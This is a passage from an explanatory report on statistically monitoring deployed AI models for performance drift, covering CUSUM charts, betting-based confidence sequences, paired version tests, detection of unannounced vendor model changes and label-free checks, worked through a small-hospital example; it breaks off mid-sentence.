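With a CUSUM, good results before a change cannot accumulate and hide bad results afterwards. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the CUSUM with the Shewhart chart, an older method that judges each case or batch separately and so discards earlier evidence. A yearly accuracy test has the same weakness because it starts afresh each January. In the paper's example, a CUSUM raises an alarm after 60 observations, although the shift is too small to see in a plot of the raw data.

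For the hospital's model, the score for an error is about seven times the score for a right answer, so staff can keep the chart in whole numbers. They add 7 for each wrong answer and subtract 1 for each right answer, but never let the total go below zero. A wrong answer, two right answers and another wrong answer would take the total to 7, 6, 5 and 12. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 53.

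A chart with no end date will raise a false alarm sooner or later, so statisticians describe it with two averages rather than a single false-alarm rate. The average time to false alarm is the average number of cases before an alarm if the model never changes. The detection delay is the average number of cases between a real change and the alarm. Raising the chart's alarm limit increases both averages.

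Write h for the limit in logarithms, I₀ for the average fall in the score per case before the change (0.0109 here) and I₁ for the average rise per case after it (0.0122). The standard approximations are

time to false alarm ≈ (eʰ − h − 1)/I₀

detection delay ≈ (h + e⁻ʰ − 1)/I₁.

Suppose the hospital accepts one false alarm every five years on average, or one every 2,000 cases. The first formula gives h = 3.26, and the second then gives a delay of about 190 cases, or just under six months. An exact calculation for the whole-number chart gives almost the same result, with one false alarm every 2,060 cases and a delay of 190.

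These figures assume the total is at zero when the model fails. If it is higher, the alarm comes sooner. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, simulated a rise from 10% to 20% with roughly one false alarm per 500 cases. The average delay was 44 cases, while the formula gives 48.

Textbooks also give a simpler rule, in which the delay is the logarithm of the time to false alarm, divided by I₁. Each case adds I₁ units of evidence on average, and rarer false alarms require more evidence. The rule works well when false alarms are extremely rare, but for the hospital it gives 620 cases, more than three times the right answer. A hospital that set its limit by the matching rule, h = ln 2,000, would wait about 540 cases for a real alarm and would get a false one only about every 450 years.

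The delay is long because each patient provides so little evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes a detector for when a language model starts to make things up. It gets about 3.5 units of evidence from each token, or fragment of text, nearly 300 times what the hospital gets from each patient. In theory, such a detector could raise the alarm within one or two tokens.

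### A chart for missed patients

The hospital can run a second chart for sensitivity, using only patients with the outcome. To detect a fall from 80% to 70%, the hospital adds ln(0.30/0.20) = +0.405 for each patient the model misses and ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.134 for each one it catches. The ratio of these scores is about 3 to 1, so the hospital can instead add 3 for each miss, subtract 1 for each catch, and raise an alarm when the total reaches 13.

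Over five years, 160 patients have the outcome. With one false alarm in that time, the formulas give a delay of 39 such patients, or 1.2 years. The whole-number chart has an exact rate of one false alarm every 154 patients and an exact delay of 38.

The table shows how the delay depends on the number of false alarms that the hospital will accept.

| One false alarm every | Delay when accuracy falls from 90% to 85% | Delay when sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% |
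|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 95 patients (3 months) | about 15 patients with the outcome (6 months) |
| 5 years | about 190 patients (6 months) | about 39 patients with the outcome (1.2 years) |
| 20 years | about 290 patients (9 months) | about 73 patients with the outcome (2.3 years) |

Much of the gain in speed comes from accepting more false alarms. A yearly test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises a false alarm about once in 20 years. If the model's accuracy falls to 85% at a random point in the year, that test detects the fall after about 430 patients on average, including those seen while waiting for the next test. A CUSUM that also raises a false alarm about once in 20 years detects it after about 290.

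A chart that averages one false alarm every five years can still raise one much sooner. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so a false alarm is about equally likely in any month. Such a chart has nearly a one-in-five chance of a false alarm in its first year and a 63% chance within five years.

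Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues (2023), in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R*, describe a stricter convention that caps the share of hospitals that get a false alarm within a set period. If only 5% of hospitals with an unchanged model may get one within five years, detecting the fall in accuracy takes about 410 patients instead of 190. The paper also lists free software that calculates limits, so a hospital need not rely on the approximations.

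### When the assumptions fail

The calculations assume that the hospital knows the model's normal error rate, gets labels promptly, and faces a sudden change of the size it chose in advance.

The hospital rarely knows the normal error rate exactly. A year of 400 cases gives an estimate of 10%, plus or minus about three percentage points. If the true rate has always been 12%, the accuracy chart will raise an alarm about every 560 cases, or every 17 months, even though the model has not changed.

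Overestimating the normal error rate delays detection. Ross and colleagues designed a chart to detect a rise from 20% to 30% and then simulated a rise from 10% to 20%. The average delay was 497 cases, compared with 44 for a chart with the right settings, because the first chart's normal rate was set at 20%.

Ross and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require a known baseline error rate. After each new case, it splits the record at every possible point and uses Fisher's exact test to compare the error rates before and after each split. When the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% after 300 cases, the method took about 56 more cases to detect the change, not much longer than the ideal chart. When the rate doubled after only 50 cases, detection took about 163 more, because 50 cases were too few to estimate the original rate well.

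Late labels add directly to the delay in detecting a failure. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) compared charts that track medical implant failures. A chart that recorded only whether each implant had failed within a year raised alarms about a year later than charts that used each failure as it happened. The delay is much longer for a school that waits years to learn who graduates. One way to avoid waiting for labels is to run a CUSUM on the model's outputs, as an NHS study did.

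The size of the change matters even more. The whole-number accuracy chart detects a fall to 80% after about 82 cases, but takes about 560 to detect a fall to 88%. A gradual decline takes longer to detect than a sudden one of the same final size because the early cases provide very little evidence.

A change in the mix of patients can also trigger an alarm, even if the model works as well as before for each kind of patient. Hospitals that monitor surgery handle this with risk adjustment, which bases each patient's score on that patient's expected risk. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend risk-adjusted CUSUM charts for surgery after comparing them in simulations with another widely used chart. The mix of patients still affects how often such a chart raises false alarms, according to *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*. An alarm limit that suits one hospital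 may therefore be wrong for another.

### Betting against the model

Newer methods let the hospital check the evidence whenever it likes, without planning the checks in advance or assuming how the scores are distributed. They are easiest to understand as a series of bets.

Suppose a sceptic doubts the claim that the model is wrong at most 10% of the time. The sceptic starts with $1 and stakes money on each case before seeing the result. A wrong answer multiplies the sceptic's money by 1.5, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.944. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

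0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1,

so the game is fair, and if the rate is lower the sceptic loses on average. Nobody can expect to profit from such a game, even by choosing cleverly when to stop. The chance that the sceptic's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. A hospital that raises an alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

The sceptic's money is an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the claim is true. The multipliers are the same likelihood ratios used in Wald's test, and the logarithm of the money is Wald's running total.

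If the true error rate is 15% from the start, the sceptic reaches $20 after about 250 cases on average. The fixed test needs roughly as many, but with betting the hospital can stop early if the evidence is strong and continue if it is not. With the same stakes, the sceptic would slowly lose money if the error rate were 12%, and might never raise the alarm. Practical methods therefore adjust the stakes as results come in.

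A confidence sequence uses the same idea to produce a range of plausible error rates. A separate sceptic bets against each possible error rate, and the range at any moment contains the rates whose sceptics have not yet reached $20. There is a 95% chance that the true rate stays inside the range throughout, whereas an ordinary 95% interval offers that chance only for a single planned look.

This protection makes the interval wider. If the model is right in 90% of 400 cases, the ordinary interval is plus or minus 2.9 points, while a standard confidence sequence tuned for about that many cases would be plus or minus about 4.5. Narrowing the confidence sequence to 2.9 points would take more than twice as many cases.

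### Tracking a deployed model's errors

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence sequences to monitor a model after deployment. The user first calculates an upper bound for the model's error rate from a set of labelled cases. As new labels arrive, the user updates a lower bound for the current error rate. The alarm goes off when the new lower bound exceeds the original upper bound by more than a preset tolerance, like the one in Dolin and colleagues' test.

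They first showed that the ordinary method is unsuitable for repeated checking. They simulated 1,000 streams of data with a fixed true average and recalculated a 90% bound as each stream grew. With the ordinary formula, the bound had soon been wrong at some point in more than 10% of the streams. With a bound based on betting, that share stayed below 10%. Correcting the ordinary formula for the number of checks also controlled the errors, but gave looser bounds than betting did.

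They then tested the method on image models. They took a network trained on clean handwritten digits and gave it blurred, shifted or scribbled-over ones in batches of 50. Only the shifted digits consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger an alarm, although shifting looks like the mildest change to a person. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs and monitored a model that gives a set of possible labels for each picture. Only the thickest fog consistently made the sets miss the right label often enough to matter.

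These experiments show that the method can tell harmful changes from harmless ones, but they had plenty of labels. Suppose the hospital has a baseline year of 400 patients with 90% accuracy and tolerates no drop. Its measured accuracy over the next 400 patients would have to fall to about 81% to set off the alarm, according to a standard formula for confidence sequences. If the hospital tolerated a drop of five points, accuracy would have to fall to about 75%.

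Podkopaev and Ramdas also explain how to turn such a test into a monitor for later changes. The user starts a new test at every case and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a 1-in-2,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 2,000 cases. The actual average can be much longer, as it was with the hospital's limit of ln 2,000.

Later work has tried to shorten the delay while keeping such guarantees. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to deployed models and shows that it finds more harmful changes sooner. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) derives the shortest possible delay as false alarms become very rare, for any measure that stays between fixed limits. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting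 Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests for excessive rises in a model's average error while controlling false alarms over time.

### Sequential audits of subgroup gaps

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, apply the betting method to gaps between groups. At each step, the auditor takes the model's outputs for one person from each group and multiplies the sceptic's money by

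1 + λ × (output for group A − output for group B).

The auditor sets the stake λ using only earlier results, so the bet is fair if the two groups have the same average. If the averages differ, the auditor learns which way to bet and the money grows. The number of steps needed to detect a gap of Δ is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², much as in tests with a fixed sample size.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. They used data on credit defaults, US census records and health insurance, and trained models with known gaps. Repeating the permutation test on each new batch without a correction greatly raised the false-alarm rate. In the few cases where the uncorrected test was faster than betting, it raised false alarms about half the time or more. Correcting for the repeated tests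 made the permutation test slower than betting in almost every comparison.

On the census data, they also switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting method still detected the gap and kept false alarms within the permitted rate, which even the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded.

A small hospital collects pairs slowly. To compare sensitivity, each bet needs one patient with the outcome from each group, and the hospital has only about six such minority patients a year. The method limits the stake so that the money can grow by at most half with each pair. Reaching $20 therefore takes at least eight pairs, or more than a year, even if the model catches every majority patient and misses every minority patient. If the model's sensitivity is 80% for the majority and 50% for the minority, even a sceptic who used the best permitted stake from the start would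 need about 32 pairs, or about five years.

An auditor who can query the model directly may learn more. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies audits that draw cases one at a time from a fixed test set and stop once the evidence is strong enough. This can reduce the number of queries, but comparing sensitivity still requires test cases with known outcomes. If the auditor uses the model's scores instead of its final yes-or-no decisions, the audit tests those decisions only indirectly.

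### The cost of running many charts

A hospital may want separate charts for accuracy, sensitivity, calibration and several patient groups. If it runs ten charts, each averaging one false alarm every five years, it should expect about two false alarms a year. Staff who keep investigating false alarms may stop taking the charts seriously.

To keep the total at one false alarm in five years, each chart would have to average one in 50 years. Detecting the fall in accuracy to 85% would then take about 360 patients instead of 190, and detecting the fall in sensitivity to 70% would take more than three years instead of 1.2. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods based on e-values for limiting false alarms when many monitors run at once. The hospital can also run fewer charts, limited to the failures that would do the most harm. False alarms also accumulate when a vendor or regulator monitors many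 sites.

A chart that tracked sensitivity in the minority group alone would have only about six patients with the outcome a year. If it were set to allow one false alarm in five years, it would need about 15 such patients, or more than two years, to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%.

Roy and colleagues tested a CUSUM on the gap between insurance groups in simulated patient records. They calculated the gap for each new batch of 1,200 patients and changed it partway through each of 48 runs, covering 16 diseases in three simulated populations. At their middle setting, the CUSUM detected 40 of the 48 changes, after an average of about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. With a stricter limit, it raised 11 false alarms but detected only 38 changes, after an average of about 3,400 patients. The hospital in the running example would need more than seven years to see 3,000 patients.

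All 27 false alarms came from one simulated population, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The populations differed in how much the gap varied before the change, so the same rule for setting the limit was too sensitive in one and not sensitive enough in the other. A deployer that copies a vendor's alarm settings could have either problem, and would need a long record of its own cases to find out which.

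## Checks that do not wait for new outcomes

A hospital with only 32 outcomes a year can take more than a year to notice that its model has begun to miss more patients. It can get some evidence sooner by testing each new version of the model on old cases, or by monitoring the model's inputs, its outputs and how often staff agree with it. These checks need few or no new labels, but most do not measure accuracy.

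### Why labels are late, costly or misleading

A hospital may not learn a patient's diagnosis or outcome for days, weeks or months, as Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) point out in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. Paying experts to label cases regularly is often too expensive. Software that extracts diagnoses from clinical notes is cheaper, but the change the hospital wants to detect may also affect the software. For example, earlier research found more negative language in notes about obese patients. If a hospital began to treat more of these patients, labels taken from the notes could become less accurate.

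*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of late labels as two clocks. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, every accuracy figure is at least 30 days out of date, but a check on incoming data can include this morning's patients.

A model can also change the outcomes that it predicts. In the running example, the model flags 26 patients who would go on to have the outcome. Suppose staff treat all the flagged patients early and prevent the outcome in 13 of the 26. The model has helped those 13 patients, but they now look like false alarms. Although the model has not changed, its measured sensitivity falls from 81% to 68%, and its measured accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, which is low enough to set off the hospital's yearly alarm.

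The error can also make the model look better than it is. Staff may order more tests for flagged patients and so find the outcome more often among them. If three of the six patients the model misses are never diagnosed, the model appears to catch 26 of 29, or 90%.

The cleanest labels come from a silent period, when the model scores patients but staff do not see the scores. Once staff act on the alerts, the hospital can get labels this clean only by withholding alerts for some patients, which may be unethical. Cases from the silent period are therefore worth keeping for later tests.

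### Testing two versions on the same cases

When a vendor releases a new version, the hospital can run it on a fixed set of labelled cases that the old version has already scored. This can take hours instead of a year. It also removes a source of chance variation, because both versions are tested on the same cases.

The standard test for this comparison is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) adapt it to language models in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*. The test ignores every case that both versions get right or both get wrong. If b is the number of cases that only the old version gets right, c is the number that only the new version gets right, and n is the total number of cases, then the measured fall in accuracy is (b − c)/n.

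To find its standard error, score each case +1 if only the old version is right, −1 if only the new version is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the fall in accuracy, δ. Squaring turns +1 and −1 into 1, so the average squared score is the share of cases on which exactly one version is right. Call this share the flip rate, f. The variance of a single score is f − δ², and δ² is usually small enough to ignore, which gives

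SE = √(f/n).

For a two-sided test with 80% power, the true fall has to be 2.8 standard errors:

δ = 2.8 × √(f/n), or n = 2.8² × f/δ².

If one version is right and the other wrong on 10% of the hospital's 400 cases, the smallest fall in accuracy the hospital can detect is 2.8 × √(0.10/400), or 4.4 percentage points. With separate samples of 400 patients each, it is 6.7 points. To detect a five-point fall, the hospital needs about 310 cases if both versions score the same ones, or about 680 from each of two periods if the samples are separate.

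At a flip rate of 10%, 40 of the 400 cases flip. If the versions are equally good, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and about 20 will favour each version. A fall of 4.4 points corresponds to about 29 flips for the worse and 11 for the better. The test detects a difference if at least 27 of the 40 flips go the same way.

The table gives the smallest fall that a two-sided test can detect at different flip rates. "None" means that too few cases would flip for the test to have 80% power, even if every flip were for the worse.

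| Share of cases that flip | 100 cases | 400 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | about 2 points | 1.3 points |
| 5% | none | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 10% | about 9 points | 4.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 20% | about 12 points | 6.2 points | 4.0 points |

Pairing helps to the extent that the two versions make the same errors. If each version were right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would flip on 18% of cases, and pairing would be no better than using separate samples. A small update is likely to flip far fewer.

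Pairing can also reduce the number of labels needed. If two versions give the same yes-or-no answer for a patient, they are both right or both wrong, so the hospital needs labels only for patients on whom the versions differ. It could run both versions on 4,000 old X-rays, find the 400 or so with different answers, and ask radiologists to read only those. This would detect a fall of 1.4 points with no more expert reading than labeling 400 ordinary cases.

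Measuring sensitivity still requires patients who had the outcome, and the hospital has only 32 a year. If 10% of them flip, that is about three patients, and a two-sided test needs at least six flips in the same direction to detect a change. But a fixed set can include patients from many years. With five years' worth, or 160 patients who had the outcome, the hospital could detect a fall in sensitivity of about seven points when a new version arrives. With a year of new patients, it could detect only a fall of 19 points or more. About 30 of the 160 are in the minority group. At a flip rate of 10%, only three of them would flip, so even this set could not show that an update had harmed the group.

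Kübler and colleagues used about 25,000 questions to test their method on language models that engineers had altered to make them cheaper to run, mostly by storing the models' numbers less precisely. One altered version of a small Llama model scored 0.8 points lower than the original, with 9.0% of answers flipping between right and wrong, and the method clearly showed that the drop was real. Another version had almost as many flips, 8.7%, but no loss of accuracy. A high flip rate therefore shows that a model has changed but not whether it has become worse.

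With 400 questions, a one-sided test would have had only about a 13% chance of detecting the 0.8-point fall. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, because they make the test longer without adding information. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness added and found that 5,604 of 12,032 questions in one test never flipped. The remaining questions, just over half of the test, included more than 85% of those that flipped between the original model and two altered versions.

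### What a fixed set of cases can miss

A generative model can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has changed it. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same model with the same settings, 1.3% of its scores flipped. When they changed only the hardware or the software that ran it, up to 2.8% did. These flips happen because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The flips go in both directions, so they do not bias the comparison, but they make small falls harder to detect. If the tool also picks its words partly at random, the flip rate can reach 20%, and the hospital should run each question several times and average the results.

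A test set also becomes less useful over time. A question about a hospital protocol needs a new answer whenever the protocol changes. If the vendor obtains the questions and trains the next version on them, the score will rise even if the tool is no better on other questions. A deployer can reduce this risk by keeping the answers private and reserving some cases that the vendor has never received.

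A retest also cannot detect a change in the hospital's patient population or laboratory equipment, because it uses the same fixed set of patients each time. For example, retests would not have detected the change in a hospital's patients when COVID-19 arrived.

### Changes that vendors do not announce

A hospital can retest a model after an update only if it knows about the update. Epic's new sepsis model kept the old name, and companies that serve language models over the internet can change them without telling users.

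Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. A language model gives a probability to each token that could come next, and some services report these probabilities. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each one model served by one company, and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They compared each day's averages with the next day's and found 37 suspected changes, or nearly one per endpoint per year. Almost all of them affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be the most stable.

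When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, some of the 37 may be false alarms, although the threshold was a strict 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation.

In laboratory tests, this kind of check could detect when a model had trained on one additional example. Running it hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Hourly testing with 100 algebra questions would cost $332 and detect fewer small changes. But only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, reported probabilities.

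*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how to detect model changes using prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the reply. An unchanged model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model makes one of them appear nearly every time. The researchers found such prompts for about three-quarters of 131 endpoints. Over 23 days, they monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier search and detected lasting changes in eight. One provider's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

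A hospital can also check a conventional risk model by resubmitting the same ten stored records each week. The model should give exactly the same score whenever it receives the same record. If a score changes, either the vendor has changed the model or something has altered the data on the way to it, and the hospital needs no statistics to tell. A school could resubmit the same ten essays to an AI marker, but it would first have to learn how much the marks vary from week to week without a change.

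The deployer can use these checks to decide when to run the slower test on labelled cases, but none of them shows whether the model has become better or worse.

Even vendors can fail to notice that their models have become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded answers from Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another, a wrong setting on a different group of servers, corrupted some answers. The third was in a compiler, the software that prepares a model to run on particular chips, and it affected a smaller model for almost two weeks.

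Willison's blog post about the faults, *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". Anthropic explained that this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the first fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September, and detailed user reports helped the company find the bugs.

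A deployer's own test would probably have missed them too. Suppose affected answers were right 60% of the time instead of 90%. In the worst hour, average accuracy would have fallen by nearly five percentage points. A 400-question test run during that hour would probably have detected the drop. When the fault affected 2% of requests, accuracy would have fallen by 0.6 points, and the same test would have had about a one-in-ten chance of detecting the drop.

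Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests, but when the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

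The service that gives other companies' software direct access to the models was unaffected. A deployer that tested the model through that service would have found nothing wrong, even though its programmers were getting worse results from the product. Retests should therefore use the same product and settings as staff do.

### Watching what goes into the model

A deployer can also compare the model's recent inputs with earlier ones, which needs no labels. Kore and colleagues tried this on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. One of their methods compresses each image into a short list of numbers, another uses the model's predictions for 14 conditions, and a third combines the two. Each method then uses a statistical test to check whether two sets of X-rays could have come from the same population.

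The combined method detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, while the model's AUROC, averaged over the conditions, hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that measuring performance is a poor way to detect a change in patients. The result also means that the alarm was not a sign that average AUROC had fallen. An average can hide a failure in one condition, however, and in further experiments the scores for single conditions changed more than the averages did.

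They also artificially changed the mix of patients, comparing sets of 4,000 images. The combined method detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it did not detect an increase in inpatients or patients over 65 until the increase reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference.

With 4,000 images in each set, the method detected a 40% increase in the proportion of men. With 500, it detected none of the increases tested. The hospital in the running example would need ten years to collect 4,000 patients.

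Simple counts and averages can work better than general methods when the deployer knows what to look for. General methods are less sensitive to any one change because they search for every kind of change at once. If half of the hospital's patients are men, an ordinary comparison of two years with 400 patients each can detect a rise to about 60%. A small hospital may therefore learn more from a few simple figures, such as average age, the share of patients from each clinic and the share of missing laboratory results.

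When an input check raises an alarm, the data feed is a good place to look first. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that corrupted data can look like a real change in the population. If the vendor retrained its model on corrupted data, the model would get worse. When there are too few labels to tell corruption from real change, they recommend alerting a person and continuing with the current model.

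### Detecting failure without labels

Some researchers try to separate harmful changes in the inputs from harmless ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) propose a method called D3M in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. The developer trains the last layer of the model to represent a range of plausible models instead of one. These alternatives mostly agree with the main model on patients like those in the training data, but disagree more on unfamiliar patients, for whom the main model is also more likely to be wrong.

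The method first records, for each of many batches of ordinary cases, how often the most dissenting alternative disagrees with the main model. It then raises an alarm if a new batch shows more disagreement than 90% of the ordinary ones, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The table shows how often it detected three changes known to reduce accuracy.

| Change | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
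|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| A new collection of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |

These numbers are promising, since the hospital sees 50 patients in about six weeks. But the heart disease results had a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs of the experiment at 50 cases, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is noisy with so few cases. No method was best throughout. One that trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones detected the change in heart patients 98% of the time with 50 cases, but the change in photographs only 4% of the time.

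Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. When they trained the model on records from before 2018 and applied it to later patients, its performance hardly fell and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained it only on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell and D3M detected the change.

A hospital cannot add D3M to a model it bought, because the method is part of how the developer trains the model. The hospital could ask for it in a contract.

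Checks that do not use new outcomes cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If a new treatment prevents half of the deaths a model predicts, the patients and their scores look the same as before, and a hospital can discover only from the outcomes that the predicted risks are now far too high.

### A trial of monitoring at two NHS trusts

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) combined several label-free signals in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. They simulated the use of two commercial chest X-ray tools at two NHS trusts, organisations that run public hospitals in Britain, by processing 898 old X-rays at one site and 564 at the other. Each site kept its data and sent only summary results to a central dashboard. Some authors are affiliated with Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

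The platform flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site as unusual. About 90% of the flagged images had real problems, such as poor positioning or a visible medical implant. The number flagged is less informative, because the researchers set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images' scores, so somewhat under 10% would have been flagged whatever their quality.

To monitor the tools' outputs, the platform ran a separate CUSUM chart for each finding, such as an enlarged aorta, and adjusted it for the patient's age and sex. Each chart was set to detect a doubling or a halving of the odds of a positive output, with about a 5% chance of a false alarm during the study. The charts raised four signals, three for one tool and one for the other, although neither vendor updated its tool in that time. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts and say that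 some signals may be chance findings. If each tool reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts, and about four false alarms would be expected.

The hospital in the running example could run this kind of chart without labels. Its model flags 15% of patients, so doubling the odds of a flag would raise the share to 26% and halving them would lower it to 8%. If the hospital accepts one false alarm every five years on each chart, the standard CUSUM formulas give a detection delay of about 80 patients (roughly two and a half months) for the rise and 140 patients (roughly four months) for the fall.

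Such a chart can catch a broken data feed or a changed threshold, but it would probably miss a serious loss of sensitivity. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, the model would flag about six fewer patients a year, and the share flagged would fall only from 15% to 13.5%. Even if the model missed all 32 patients with the outcome and raised its usual 34 false alarms, it would still flag 8.5% of patients. The share can also stay the same while the model flags the wrong people.

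FAMOS also tracked how often staff agreed with the tools. Four readers at each site reviewed 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months, and either accepted or rejected the tool's whole output. Agreement did not rise at the first site, but there was a statistically significant rise at the second, from about 70% to just over 80% in the fitted model. No individual reader's CUSUM chart crossed its limits.

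Luis and colleagues chose 18 cases per session to detect a medium-sized trend over all ten sessions. A single session gives only a rough estimate, because at 70% agreement the 95% margin for 18 cases is about 21 points either way. They note that the rise in agreement may have occurred because the readers learned when the tool was right or because they stopped checking it carefully, which is called automation bias. Telling these explanations apart requires the true diagnoses, which the study did not use.

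A fall in agreement is just as ambiguous, since the tool may have got worse or the staff may have become more sceptical. In either case, the hospital can ask an expert to read the X-rays on which staff and the tool disagree. It should include some on which they agree, because both may make the same mistakes.

The study has results on inputs and outputs for the first site only, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and had already deleted the second site's by the time the researchers extracted data there. Luis and colleagues recommend that hospitals decide in advance how long to keep monitoring data. A small hospital has more reason to do this, because it needs several years of records for most comparisons.

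The study showed that hospitals can run such a system. X-rays appeared on the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after entering the platform. The researchers did not measure the accuracy of either tool, so they could not tell whether any of the signals accompanied a real failure.

### Combining a few labels with many automatic judgements

A deployer can turn an easily collected signal into evidence about accuracy by checking it against a small number of labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a formal way to do this.

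Suppose a hospital's language model drafts 20,000 discharge summaries a year. Clinicians check a random sample of 400 and find 360 acceptable, or 90%, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. A second language model, the judge, checks all 20,000 and passes 92%. With so many summaries, the judge's figure has almost no sampling error, but the judge may pass summaries that clinicians would reject.

The clinicians' sample shows how lenient it is. The judge passes 372 of the same 400 drafts, or 93%, which is three points more than the clinicians do. The method subtracts this excess from the judge's overall figure:

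estimate = judge's rate on all drafts + (clinicians' rate − judge's rate on the sample)

= 92% + (90% − 93%) = 89%.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the correction. Write d for the share of sampled drafts on which the clinicians and the judge disagree, n for the size of the sample and N for the number of drafts that the judge checks. If the judge passes a share q of them, then

SE ≈ √(d/n + q(1 − q)/N).

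The disagreement rate d has the same role as the flip rate in McNemar's test. If the clinicians and the judge disagree on 16 of the 400 drafts, d is 4%, the standard error is about one point and the 95% margin is 2.0 points. Without the judge, clinicians would have to check nearly 900 drafts for the same precision. If the hospital took a sample like this in two successive years and the disagreement rate stayed the same, it could detect a fall of about four points instead of 6.7.

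The gain depends on how good the judge is. If it disagreed with the clinicians on 36 drafts, or 9%, the method would be no more precise than the clinicians' sample alone, because the variance of the clinicians' verdicts is also 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1). A refinement of the method gives an unreliable judge less weight, so in large samples it cannot be less precise than the clinicians' verdicts alone.

The clinicians' sample also has to be random and recent. If the vendor updates the drafting tool and the new version makes errors the judge cannot detect, last year's correction will be too small. The hospital therefore needs new labels every period, though fewer than it would without a judge. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines the same correction with limits that allow repeated checks.

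The method suits tasks where a judge can see whether an answer is good, such as summaries, essay marks and replies to staff questions. It helps much less with the model in the running example, which predicts something that has not yet happened. A second model could guess which of the 400 patients will have the outcome, but it would often be wrong and would probably miss many of the same patients as the first. The hospital's estimate of sensitivity would still depend mainly on its 32 patients with known outcomes.

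## Pooling results across sites

Pooling means combining the results of several deployers of the same model. The hospital in the running example sees about six minority patients a year who have the outcome, so twenty such hospitals would together see about 120. Pooling therefore gives evaluators more outcomes to work with, which label-free checks cannot do, but the pooled average may describe some of the hospitals badly.

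### What twenty hospitals can detect together

Suppose 20 hospitals like the one in the running example compare one year's accuracy with the next year's. Each period now contains 20 × 400 = 8,000 patients. If accuracy changes by the same amount everywhere, the smallest fall they can detect with 80% power is

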